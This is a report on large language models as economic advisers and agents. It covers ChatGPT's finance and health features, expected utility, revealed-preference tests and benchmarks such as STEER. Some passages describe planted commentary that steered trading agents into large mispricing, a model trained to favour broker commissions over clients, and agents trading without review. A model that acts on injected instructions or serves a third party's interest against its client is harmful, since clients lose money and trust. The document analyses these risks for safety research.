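# Large language models as agents in economic decisions: financial advice, medical choices and delegated action

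## What it means for a model to decide rationally, and where models now advise

A large language model is a computer system that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer written prompts in text. People ask these models about investing, saving, debt and medical care. Software companies also use them to build agents, which make decisions or take actions for someone, with or without tools such as a web browser or a payment card. Many of the questions are economic decisions in the broad sense that a person with limited money, time or health has to choose between options without being sure how any will turn out. Economists and psychologists have long studied how people make such choices and how often they make them inconsistently, and researchers now run similar tests on models. These tests examine how a model chooses rather than whether its facts are right, since a model can have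 every fact about mortgages right and still recommend the wrong one.

### What people can do today

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a health service within its chatbot ChatGPT, to a small group of early users. They could link their medical records and fitness apps so that answers took account of their own test results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The company said the product was meant to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

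On 23 July, OpenAI began extending the feature to adults in the United States on its free and paid consumer plans, and raised its usage claim to 300 million people a week (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). In January, linked health records stayed inside a dedicated space, but OpenAI then found that, among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. Users can now let the model draw on medications, lab results or sleep data in any conversation, either by approving each request or by allowing all of them at once. An answer about where to eat, for example, may depend on a dietary restriction in the user's records.

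The personal finance feature, called Finances, followed on 15 May 2026, first for US subscribers to the paid Pro plan. Users can link bank, card and investment accounts at more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid, a company that passes financial data from banks to apps. ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and debts. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that more than 200 million people a month already asked ChatGPT about money. Subscribers to the Plus plan had access by 25 June, and OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, now lists free users in the United States as well. Infobae's *ChatGPT ya permite ver el puntaje crediticio* (2026) reports that OpenAI added credit reports and scores from the credit bureau Experian in September. OpenAI also has a version of ChatGPT for hospitals, which it announced on 8 January (OpenAI,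 2026), and one for people who work in finance, to which it has added data from commercial providers.

All the usage figures are the company's own claims. They count people who ask questions, not people who have linked a record or an account. The health figure is weekly and the finance figure is monthly. Neither shows how many people follow the answers.

The Finances feature gives ChatGPT no control over the user's money, so it cannot make transfers, pay bills, place trades or change retirement contributions. This was still true on 12 November 2026, when OpenAI brought the feature to its Mac application, as Sina's *Mac版ChatGPT新增“财务”入口* (2026) reported. A day later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a separate tool that lets agents pay by card on shopping sites, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. The user stores a card once, then reviews the items,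 total and card before each purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one, as The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains.

### Informing, recommending and acting

The damage a bad answer can do depends on how much the user relies on it. A model informs when it reports or explains something and leaves the choice open. It recommends when it picks an option and the user decides whether to follow it. It acts when it carries out the choice. Among the sample questions on OpenAI's help page, "What bills are coming up?" is a request for information, and "How much cash should I keep in checking?" is a request for a recommendation. OpenAI nevertheless describes all the responses as informational and leaves the user responsible for the decision.

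The launch post for Finances gives a complete example of a recommendation. A user with a salary of $110,000 asks for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. The recommended plan includes monthly caps of $450 on restaurants and $300 on shopping, a weekly target for groceries, and an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings. The user only has to set up the transfer at the bank.

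ChatGPT Wallet lies somewhere between recommending and acting. The user must approve every payment, but the agent may already have searched the shops and narrowed the choice, and the approval screen doesn't cover the options it ruled out. OpenAI expects more delegation later, with users setting spending limits, product categories or time periods and approving purchases in advance. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* notes that these controls are planned and not part of the first release. Under such rules, no person would review the individual purchase. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* quotes Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, as saying that the move from recommending to purchasing "requires a whole different level of trust".

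For now, models act for users much less often than they advise them. DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from AI agents, and Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its site shortly after its release, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. An earlier OpenAI product, Instant Checkout, let ChatGPT find and buy a specific item. The Next Web reports that few people used it and that OpenAI retired it in March 2026. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June, they did not yet know exactly what users would see, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

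### Expected utility

Economists judge a choice under uncertainty by its expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a particular person. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the outcomes, p their probabilities, and u the person's utility function.

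Suppose an insurer offers a customer £400 to settle a disputed claim. If she goes to court instead, she has a 50% chance of £1,000 and a 50% chance of nothing, ignoring legal costs. If she is risk-neutral, she values every pound equally, so her utility is the amount of money she receives. Going to court has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, compared with 400 for the settlement, so she should go to court.

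A risk-averse client gains less from each extra pound than from the one before, and the square root is a simple function with that property. If she has no other money, the settlement is worth √400 = 20 and court is worth 0.5 × √1,000, or about 15.8, so she should take the £400. She should take any offer above £250, because √250 is also about 15.8.

Her savings also matter. With £225 in the bank, settling leaves her with £625, whose square root is 25. Court leaves her with either £1,225 or £225, whose square roots, 35 and 15, average 25, so she has no reason to prefer either course. With more in the bank she should go to court, although her utility function has not changed. Opposite recommendations about the same offer can therefore both be right, and an adviser who knows only the offer cannot tell which to give.

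### What consistency requires

Economic rationality means making choices consistent with maximising one utility function, given reasonable beliefs. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, even if she never calculates it. She must be able to compare any two options, and no outcome may be so good or so bad that no odds could offset it. The other two conditions, transitivity and independence, are easier to break without noticing.

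Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A saver violates it if she prefers a fixed-rate bond to a share fund, an instant-access account to the bond, and the share fund to the instant-access account. If she starts with the share fund and pays £5 for each switch to something she prefers, after three switches she holds the share fund again and has £15 less. A model that ranked the products this way would give advice that depended on which two the client asked about.

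Independence means that adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both options should not reverse a preference. A traveller who prefers the train to the coach should still prefer it if there is a 30% chance that her meeting will fall through and she will stay at home with a full refund either way. Similarly, if the insurance claimant prefers a sure £400 to a 50% chance of £1,000, she should still prefer the £400 option when a coin toss first decides whether she gets anything. She would then be choosing a 50% chance of £400 over a 25% chance of £1,000 (10 against 7.9 on the square-root function). Many people switch in choices of this type. Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953, and some decision theorists defend the switch as reasonable. A breach of independence is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a breach of transitivity.

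The theory implicitly assumes that wording does not affect a rational choice, because it represents options only by their outcomes and probabilities. A patient who would accept an operation after which 90 of 100 patients survive should also accept one after which 10 of 100 die. When wording alone changes the choice, psychologists call it a framing effect. Framing effects matter for chatbots because two clients in identical positions will rarely type the same sentence.

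A tester can check all three conditions without first deciding what the right advice is, which makes them convenient for experiments. But they are only a minimum, since a model that advised every client to put all their money into lottery tickets could meet all three.

### Three ways a recommendation goes wrong

A model can give bad advice because it states a false fact, puts the wrong probability on an outcome, or has the facts and probabilities right but still makes the wrong choice for the client. For example, the claimant with no savings and the square-root function ought to take the £400, but any of these three errors could lead a model to tell her to go to court.

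- The model may have the award wrong. If it takes the claim to be worth £2,000, court comes to 0.5 × √2,000, or 22.4, which beats 20.
- The odds may be the problem. With an 80% chance of winning £1,000, court comes to 25.3.
- With the award and the odds both correct, the model may treat her as risk-neutral, and then 500 beats 400.

Each kind of error needs a different check. An error about the size of the award can be found by looking up the amount. An error in a probability is harder to detect, because losing one case does not refute a forecast of 50%. Only a long run of cases can show whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To detect a wrong choice, one has to know the client's preferences or find inconsistencies in the model's choices.

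A model with access to a user's accounts and records can still work from false facts. OpenAI warns that a spending breakdown may count transfers, card repayments or duplicate transactions as spending, and that a medication list may include drugs the patient has stopped taking. The sample savings plan also contains an arithmetic error. It lists about $1,620 on dining, $1,250 on shopping and $1,450 on transport over the 14 weeks from 1 February to 9 May, or roughly $500, $390 and $450 a month. Caps of $450, $300 and $400 would therefore save about $190 a month, not the $550 given in the plan. Even with the tightest grocery target and the planned subscription cuts, the total saving is about $345, but the user is supposed to transfer $500 automatically. The numbers may well be invented for illustration, but a real user with those accounts would have to find the other $155 elsewhere.

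Test scores seldom distinguish between wrong facts, wrong odds and wrong choices. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to evaluate the feature. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100 on the company's internal benchmark. OpenAI describes the score as a weighted composite of expert-graded quality and accuracy. An outsider cannot tell from the score alone which kinds of error accounted for the lost points.

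### Whose utility

An investor can act on her own preferences without being able to describe them, but an adviser has to maximise the client's utility and so must first learn something about it, such as how large a loss she could bear, when she will need the money and what she would give up to have more of it. A model that applied its own fixed preferences, however consistently, would be a poor adviser to anyone who did not share them.

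One sample question for Finances, quoted in Mint's *You can now connect bank accounts, track spending*, is whether the user can afford a lower-paying job that leaves more flexibility to be at home with the kids. Bank data can largely show whether the household could pay its bills on the smaller salary. If it could, the answer depends on how much the parent values the time at home, which the data don't show.

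OpenAI's remedy is a feature it calls financial memories. A user can tell ChatGPT about a planned car purchase, a loan from parents or a minimum balance to keep in the current account, and ChatGPT can save the detail for later conversations. This helps with goals that the user thinks to mention, but users are less likely to bring up their willingness to bear losses unprompted. That willingness is also missing from the launch post's list of what a helpful response must take into account (income, spending, balances, debts, goals and timing). OpenAI does add that a response should be clear about its assumptions and about when more information is needed.

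The sample savings plan contains no questions for the user. It lists dining and shopping among the biggest savings without any information about which she would miss least. She could object in her next message, as many people would in an ordinary conversation, but she would first have to notice that the plan rests on a guess about her preferences. Her past spending is weak evidence of what she values, since $500 a month in restaurants may be a pleasure she would give up last or a habit she has been trying to break.

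## Why rationality becomes a safety matter once people rely on the advice

A savings plan based on a guess about the user's preferences does little harm if she reads it, disagrees and changes it. It can do much more harm if she trusts it, if she can't undo the result, or if software carries it out before she looks. Such cases are the reason to treat consistent choice as a safety property, one that a model needs if people are to depend on it without serious harm. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) make the general claim in *STEER* that deciding whether to trust an agent requires a way to assess its economic rationality. Andrew Lo, a professor of finance at MIT, and Jillian Ross, a computer scientist there, provide much of the detailed argument about financial advice.

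### Knowing and choosing

Developers usually demonstrate a model's ability with questions that have known answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that a model can reason well and still show no stable preference when it must choose between competing ends.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, found a gap of this kind in medicine. They gave four models patient records and told them how much worse it would be to miss a future case of diabetes than to raise a false alarm, or the reverse. The models' internal activity held information about both the patient's risk and which error was worse. But their answers shifted consistently in the right direction, as the relative harm of the two errors changed, in only 2 of 12 combinations of model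 and wording. The result shows that a model can hold relevant information that its answers don't reliably reflect. The models were small or old by current standards, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in the newest systems.

### Losses that do not cancel out

Opposite errors can do very different amounts of harm. A portfolio that loses half its value must double to recover. A thirty-year-old may have time to wait, but a retiree who sells part of the portfolio every month to pay her bills may not. Lo and Ross (2024), in *Generative AI from Theory to Practice*, warned that badly trained models could cause irreparable losses to people's savings. In medicine, Liu and colleagues note that a missed disease is usually considered worse than a false alarm, so even a low probability of disease can justify action.

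Risk aversion widens the gap. With the square-root function from the insurance example, a client with £10,000 has a utility of 100. A gain of £3,600 raises it to about 117, while a loss of £3,600 lowers it to 80. If an adviser's mistakes gain her £3,600 as often as they lose it, they cancel out in pounds but lower her average utility. A score that counts all errors equally misses this loss. Weighing how much harm different errors would do is part of the choice, so a model that does this inconsistently may do well on such a score and still fail where mistakes do the most harm.

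### What the client can check

People often seek advice because they can't work out the answer themselves, so they are left to judge the advice by how it sounds. In *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, Woods (2026) reports Lo's warning that models deliver good and bad financial advice "with the same pleasant and convincing affect".

Even an expert would struggle to find an inconsistency in a single answer. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) make this point about heuristic collapse, their term for advice that depends on one or two inputs even though the client gave many that matter. A portfolio for a woman of sixty may look sensible on its own. She would discover the fault only if she entered her details again with an age of thirty and got the same portfolio. Very few clients would think to do this, and a firm that reviewed answers one at a time would miss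 the fault too. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which doctors often overlooked a model's errors, so professional training doesn't guarantee that someone will notice them.

In *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?*, Vereckey reports Lo's suggestion of having several models criticise one another's conclusions. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 would mean the errors are unrelated and 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly together. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. These figures come from forecasting rather than retirement planning, but they suggest that a second model is a weaker check than a second person.

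### The same error for many clients

Suppose a million people ask for advice on how much cash to keep for emergencies, and 2% get a bad answer. In one case, each person has a separate adviser, and the advisers' errors are independent and equally likely for every client. In the other, everyone uses the same model, which gives good advice to people on a salary but always tells freelancers, who make up 2% of the clients, to keep too little.

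| | Independent advisers | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with bad advice | about 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Freelancers with bad advice | about 400 | 20,000 |
| Clients whose second opinion is also bad | about 400 | 20,000 |

With the shared model, the overall error rate is still 2%, but a freelancer's risk of bad advice rises from 2% to 100%. If everyone got a second opinion from an independent adviser who is also wrong 2% of the time, only 0.02 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 400 people would get bad advice twice. A second opinion from the shared model would repeat the same mistake for all 20,000 freelancers. If a recession then cuts freelance work, they all run out of cash together and may have to sell investments in the same few weeks.

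*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) uses the term outcome homogenization for the pattern in which the same people do badly with every decision-maker. In its tests, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing a model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. Real products may use the same model with different instructions and data, so the invented case is an extreme.

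Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics exaggerate the dangers of a single shared algorithm. They write mainly about hiring, where a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of applicants without one, however many algorithms employers use. That argument does not apply to advice, because the number of clients who get bad advice is not fixed. They also argue that a fault in one algorithm may be easier to detect and remove than faults scattered across many, and this applies better to advice. A single update could correct the advice to all 20,000 freelancers, but only if someone had compared freelancers with other clients and noticed the pattern.

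Correlated errors also matter when many models trade in one market. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a formula for the variance of the average error:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

N is the number of agents, σ² the variance of each agent's error and ρ the average correlation between two agents' errors. As more agents join, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second stays the same. The researchers then had seven models respond to 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each response that the gap between price and true value did not explain. That part isn't always a mistake, but it serves as the error in the formula. About half of its variance would remain even with an unlimited number of such models. More capable models also behaved more alike, though this finding rests on 21 pairs drawn from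 only seven models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides similar evidence, however, with more accurate models making more similar errors on multiple-choice questions.

In a simulated market, similar behaviour among models did no harm as long as the information they shared was right. Replacing random traders with models brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every agent commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling them to trade on the lower figure. When models made up the whole market, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Because the commentary told the agents how to trade, the experiment partly measured how readily they followed instructions.

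### Paying to go round in a circle

The saver with circular preferences lost £15 in one round of switches. An agent can repeat the mistake for as long as it has access to a client's money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent manages £20,000. It prefers a share fund to a bond fund, a property fund to the share fund, and the bond fund to the property fund. It starts with the bond fund. Each week, a broker offers to swap the agent's fund for one it prefers, at a fee of £20.

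After three weeks the agent holds the bond fund again and the client has £60 less. After 51 weeks it has completed this cycle 17 times. Ignoring any change in the funds' value, the client has paid £1,020, or just over 5% of her money. Someone reviewing any one of the trades would see the agent moving to a fund it preferred. If the agent had ranked the three funds consistently, it would have made at most two swaps before reaching its favourite and refusing further offers.

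Economists call this a money pump, and Buchanan and Foster give it as a reason unstable preferences are a liability once someone delegates a decision. An agent that reviewed its holdings every week could run up the fees even if nobody tried to exploit it.

Buchanan and Foster found few cycles when they asked 12 models to choose between portfolios. Four models had none in the scored choices, although the weakest of the 12, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored only 0.857 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found significant cycles in all seven models they tested, on questions ranging from which joke is funnier to whom a runaway car should hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.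 Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the pattern.

Circular choices between ordinary investments therefore look uncommon, but a seller has another way to exploit an inconsistent agent. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other. The ranking mostly stayed the same, so a useless extra product would be most likely to change the choice when the agent was close to indifferent, even though the client might have a clear preference.

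### Acting without review

A user who can't follow a model's reasoning may still refuse its recommendation because she remembers a tuition bill due next month or finds the amount too large. If she has given an agent advance permission to trade or buy, she loses that chance to refuse. Woods reports Lo's view that letting agents invest independently "would be a bad mistake at this time", although Lo expects it to happen eventually.

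Speed makes the problem worse. Lo and Ross recall the software fault that brought down Knight Capital, one of the largest American broker-dealers, in 2012, and ask readers to imagine ordinary investors with similar software connected to their brokerage accounts. Knight had professional staff and advanced technology, whereas a retail client may be asleep when the agent trades.

Better instructions also can't prevent every bad choice because, as Buchanan and Foster argue, no one can state in advance their preferences for every decision an agent may face. When the instructions don't cover a decision, the model's default preferences determine what it chooses.

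### Consistent for whom?

Consistency alone does not show whose interests an agent serves. According to Woods, Lo has pointed out that a brokerage could instruct a model to favour products that earn commission. A model that always chose the highest commission would be consistent while harming the client. Heuristic collapse could be just as consistent, since a model can apply a bad rule without exception.

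Defaults can fail a client even when no one intends it. Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model avoided risk when the prompt said nothing about the investor's wishes. In their formula a portfolio's score is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary, and β the aversion to risk. Take one portfolio with μ = 5 and σ = 10, and another with μ = 9 and σ = 25. For the Chinese model Qwen 3 (8B), β is about 0.0031, which gives scores of 4.6 and 6.8, so the formula predicts the riskier portfolio. For the French model Ministral 3, β is about 0.0114, the scores are 3.6 and 1.0, and the prediction is the safer one. Both choices can be consistent, but at most one suits a client who strictly prefers one portfolio to the other.

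This objection is correct, and it is why the law requires more of human advisers than coherence. Ross and Lo describe a duty to consider a client's age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash as well as willingness to take risks. Lo and Ross treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts for another has different aims. Making a model more consistent does not solve it. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model to show a chosen attitude to risk with high precision, and a broker could use the same method to train in preferences that suited the broker.

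### Compared with human advisers

People are inconsistent too. Lo and Ross acknowledge that people do not always act rationally and that compassion, envy and regret affect their choices. In Woods's article, Lo adds that human advisers can also be very wrong. Many people can't afford an adviser, so their alternative to a model may be no adviser at all. If a model's advice is flawed but still better than what its users would otherwise have, withholding it could do more harm than offering it.

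So it is right to compare a model with human advisers when deciding whether to offer it, but the comparison has to cover more than the average number of mistakes. In the freelancer example, the model and the human advisers had the same error rate, but the model was more dangerous to one group. Human advisers also face penalties if they put their own interests first, whereas chatbots "will not go to prison", as Lo says in Vereckey's article.

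Clients' inconsistency is one reason to want a steadier adviser. Lo and Ross note that investors overstate their tolerance for risk when markets rise and understate it after losses. A model that followed each new answer would have such a client buy shares after prices rose and sell them after prices fell. Lo and Ross add that investors often need an adviser's support in a downturn to avoid decisions that would lower their returns. The adviser must still distinguish passing panic from a real change of mind, such as a new wish to retire early, and consistency provides no rule for doing so.

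### From artificial choices to real advice

A model could also fail a test based on artificial lotteries and still advise well. Buchanan and Foster had their models choose by giving a single letter, with no written reasoning, and they compare the result to fast, intuitive human judgement. They limit their conclusion to the trade-offs between risk and return that they studied. A chatbot that asks about a client's debts and writes out a plan is doing something quite different. Models also change quickly. According to Vereckey, Lo became much more optimistic about AI retirement advice after the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

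This is the strongest of the three objections, because a lottery test, whether passed or failed, proves little about advice to a real client. A failure is only a reason to look for the same fault in realistic advice. A tester can do that by describing the same client to a model in different words, which should not change the recommendation, and then changing a fact that should. Liu and colleagues' study of diabetes was closer to practice than a lottery and still found the fault, although its models also answered with a single word and no written reasoning.

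### Necessary but not sufficient

Suppose two clients have the same money, needs and preferences but phrase their question differently, and a model recommends shares to one and bonds to the other. Unless the two options are equally good for them, one client has received worse advice, and we can tell this without knowing which option is better. An inconsistent adviser may be right in one case, but clients can't rely on it to be right in the next.

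Reliable advice therefore requires the model to be consistent on the client's behalf. The model also needs correct facts and sound probabilities, and it must apply the client's own preferences.

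## Laboratory tests of consistent choice

To test whether someone's choices are consistent, economists can give her a budget to divide between two goods, change the prices and ask again. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. In each round the model had 100 points to spend on goods A and B at randomly generated prices. The goods differed between four versions of the test:

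- risk: two securities, only one of which would pay out, with an even chance for each
- time: a payment today and a payment in a month
- social: money for the model and money for a randomly matched stranger
- food: meat and tomatoes

Each set had 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 100 sets of each version, for 10,000 decisions in all. The test measures only whether GPT's choices are consistent with one another, so it does not matter that GPT has no use for goods such as tomatoes.

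### How a consistency score works

The method relies on revealed preference. If a buyer picks one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice shows that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle would have left her with points to spare, she must like the first more, because she could have bought the other and spent the remaining points on more goods.

Suppose security A pays £1 per unit if a fair coin lands heads, and B pays £1 per unit if it lands tails. A buyer makes these two choices:

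| | Price of A | Price of B | She buys | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 point | 2 points | 20 A and 40 B | 80 points |
| Round 2 | 2 points | 1 point | 40 A and 20 B | 80 points |

She spends all 100 points each time. In round 1 she could have bought the round 2 bundle for 80 points, so by choosing 20 A and 40 B she reveals that she prefers that bundle. In round 2 she reveals the opposite preference, and no utility function can rank each bundle above the other.

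The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices fits some well-behaved utility function exactly when the choices contain no such contradiction, either between two bundles or through a chain of several. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

One small slip in 25 rounds can violate GARP, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). Researchers shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear, and the score is the fraction of the budget that remains. In the example, the score is 0.8. When each round's budget is counted as 80 points, neither bundle costs less than the budget in the other round, so the buyer could like the two equally.

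The missing 0.2 is the fifth of her budget that she wasted. Because the coin is fair, £20 on heads and £40 on tails is the same gamble as £40 on heads and £20 on tails, and she could have bought it for 80 points both times.

A buyer can get a perfect score of 1 simply by always spending 50 points on each good, whatever the prices, because these choices maximise the quantity of A multiplied by the quantity of B. But if she needed money only when the coin landed heads, this rule would waste half her points.

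### GPT against human buyers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of the task. The table gives average CCEI scores.

| | People, standard form | GPT, standard form | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
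| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard form, GPT was slightly more consistent than people, and between 81 and 95 of its 100 sets of choices contained no contradiction. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

The rewording changed only how prices were stated, from the standard "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". A good priced at 0.5 units per point was now priced at 2 points per unit, so the budgets were the same. GPT's consistency scores fell in all four versions. In the social version, 88% of the sets scored below 0.9, and GPT tended to buy relatively more of a good as it became relatively more expensive. People's consistency also fell, but not as much.

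In the third form, the model picked from 11 bundles on the same budget line instead of naming its own amounts, and its consistency again fell more than people's did. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT falls back on phrases common in its training text, which lead it to split evenly when the prices look unfamiliar and to choose all or nothing when given a list. That can't be the whole explanation, because a buyer who split her points evenly every time would get the top consistency score of 1.

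The researchers also told GPT to decide as different kinds of people, such as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education. Neither its consistency nor its estimated preferences changed, which they find reassuring about fairness. This is less reassuring in an adviser, because the human participants' consistency and preferences did vary with such characteristics. Their estimated preferences were also far more spread out than GPT's.

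### STEER and its answer key

A budget task tests one kind of consistency, while Raman and colleagues' STEER benchmark divides rational decision-making into 64 abilities, or "elements". The simplest are arithmetic and probability. Others include having transitive preferences, ignoring money already spent, and predicting what a rival will do. The hardest involve choosing on behalf of a group, as in voting rules and auctions.

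The researchers wrote templates for 49 of the elements, and GPT-4 Turbo turned these into 24,500 multiple-choice questions. Human checkers accepted 98.5% of a sample of 2,450. Most elements appear in several domains, such as finance and medicine, and at several grade levels modelled on school years. A grade 3 question might offer a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with two outcomes, while the grade 4 version offers a choice between two gambles.

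GPT-4 Turbo did best of the 14 models, answering 63.6% of the questions correctly, although it had also written them. On the most basic skills, its score was about three-quarters of the way from guessing to perfect. At grades 3 and 4 it was about halfway, and from grade 9 it did no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to the level of guessing at grade 7. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, could not reliably beat guessing overall.

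Many of the grade 9 questions present a strategic game as a table of payoffs. On one element, the opponent's action is given and the model only has to pick the action that pays it the most, but GPT-4 Turbo scored below chance. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that models can struggle with tables, so some of this failure may come from misreading the payoffs rather than choosing badly between them.

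A low STEER score can reflect either inconsistent choices or consistent caution, because the answer key treats every extra pound as equally valuable so that each question has one right answer. It would mark the risk-averse insurance claimant wrong for taking the £400 instead of going to court. The researchers say they chose this key for simplicity, not because it is right for everyone.

There is also a problem with the scale. Raman and colleagues report normalised accuracy, which corrects for the fact that guessing is easier when a question has fewer options. Their preprint defines it as

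normalised accuracy = (a − g) / g

where a is the share of correct answers and g the share that guessing would get. The text gives its range as −1 to 1. But on a question with four options, g is 0.25 and a perfect model would score 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Elsewhere the text treats the score as the share of the gap between guessing and perfection that a model has closed, which would be (a − g) / (1 − g). That formula does stop at 1, but with four options it can't go below −1/3. A range of −1 to 1 would need one divisor for scores above chance and another for scores below it.

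Plain accuracy ranks the leading models in the same order as the normalised scores, but the gaps between the normalised scores are harder to trust. GPT-4 Turbo answered 63.6% of questions correctly and Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 41.7%, yet their normalised scores were 0.33 and 0.29.

### Worst cases and missing foundations

A model's average score can hide poor performance on the subject a user cares about. If a model answers 95% of questions about job offers correctly, 90% about investments and 55% about medical treatments, its average is 80%. On STEER's measure of domain robustness, it would score 55%, the lowest of the three.

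When GPT-4 Turbo had to pick the option with the highest expected utility, it did worst at choosing between medical treatments. Its answers there became more erratic, without leaning towards or away from risk. Raman and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the model to treat medical topics as sensitive. GPT-3.5 Turbo was most prone to the sunk cost fallacy when the investment was a medical project.

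STEER also uses a graph to record which abilities depend on others. For example, playing a best response requires finding the highest payoff, and maximising expected utility requires computing an expectation. The benchmark penalises a model that does better on an advanced ability than on a prerequisite. If a model scores 0.6 on best responses, 0.8 on one prerequisite and 0.4 on another, the penalty is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the prerequisite at 0.8 adds nothing.

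A model with a large penalty may have learned what the advanced questions look like, and it could fail when the same problem is worded differently. The models nearly always did better on the foundational questions than on the advanced ones, as they should. The main exception was that they were better at finding equilibria in games than at eliminating strategies no sensible player would use. Raman and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in their equilibrium questions.

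The models also improved when they explained their reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's normalised score rose from 0.08 to 0.51 on questions about the certainty effect, a tendency to give sure outcomes extra weight, and from 0.39 to 0.87 on a related test with losses. So an agent's consistency depends partly on whether its developer lets it work through a decision.

### Preferences and beliefs in larger models

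Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that some of these faults disappeared as models improved, while others got worse. They tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, with a large recent model, a smaller one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model answered each of 16 classic psychology questions 100 times. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as how likely something is, and six concerned preferences, or what to choose once the odds are known.

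One preference question comes in two parts. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the model can end up with $1,500 for certain or take an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain gain but gamble to avoid the certain loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did this all 100 times.

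The next table shows how often the four large recent models gave the typical human answer to each preference question, in per cent.

| Bias | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing safe with gains, gambling with losses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss aversion (losses count for more than equal gains) | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Distorted weighting of probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
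| Narrow framing (judging linked decisions separately) | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion (avoiding unknown odds) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Extra impatience when a reward is immediate | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

A zero does not always mean a rational answer. On probability weighting, for example, Claude and Gemini gave answers that were neither rational nor typical of people.

The same models did much better on questions about beliefs. All four always avoided the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely. They also never judged two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly right on all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight each, and Llama 3 70B on five. Llama was still overconfident, and irrelevant numbers influenced its estimates.

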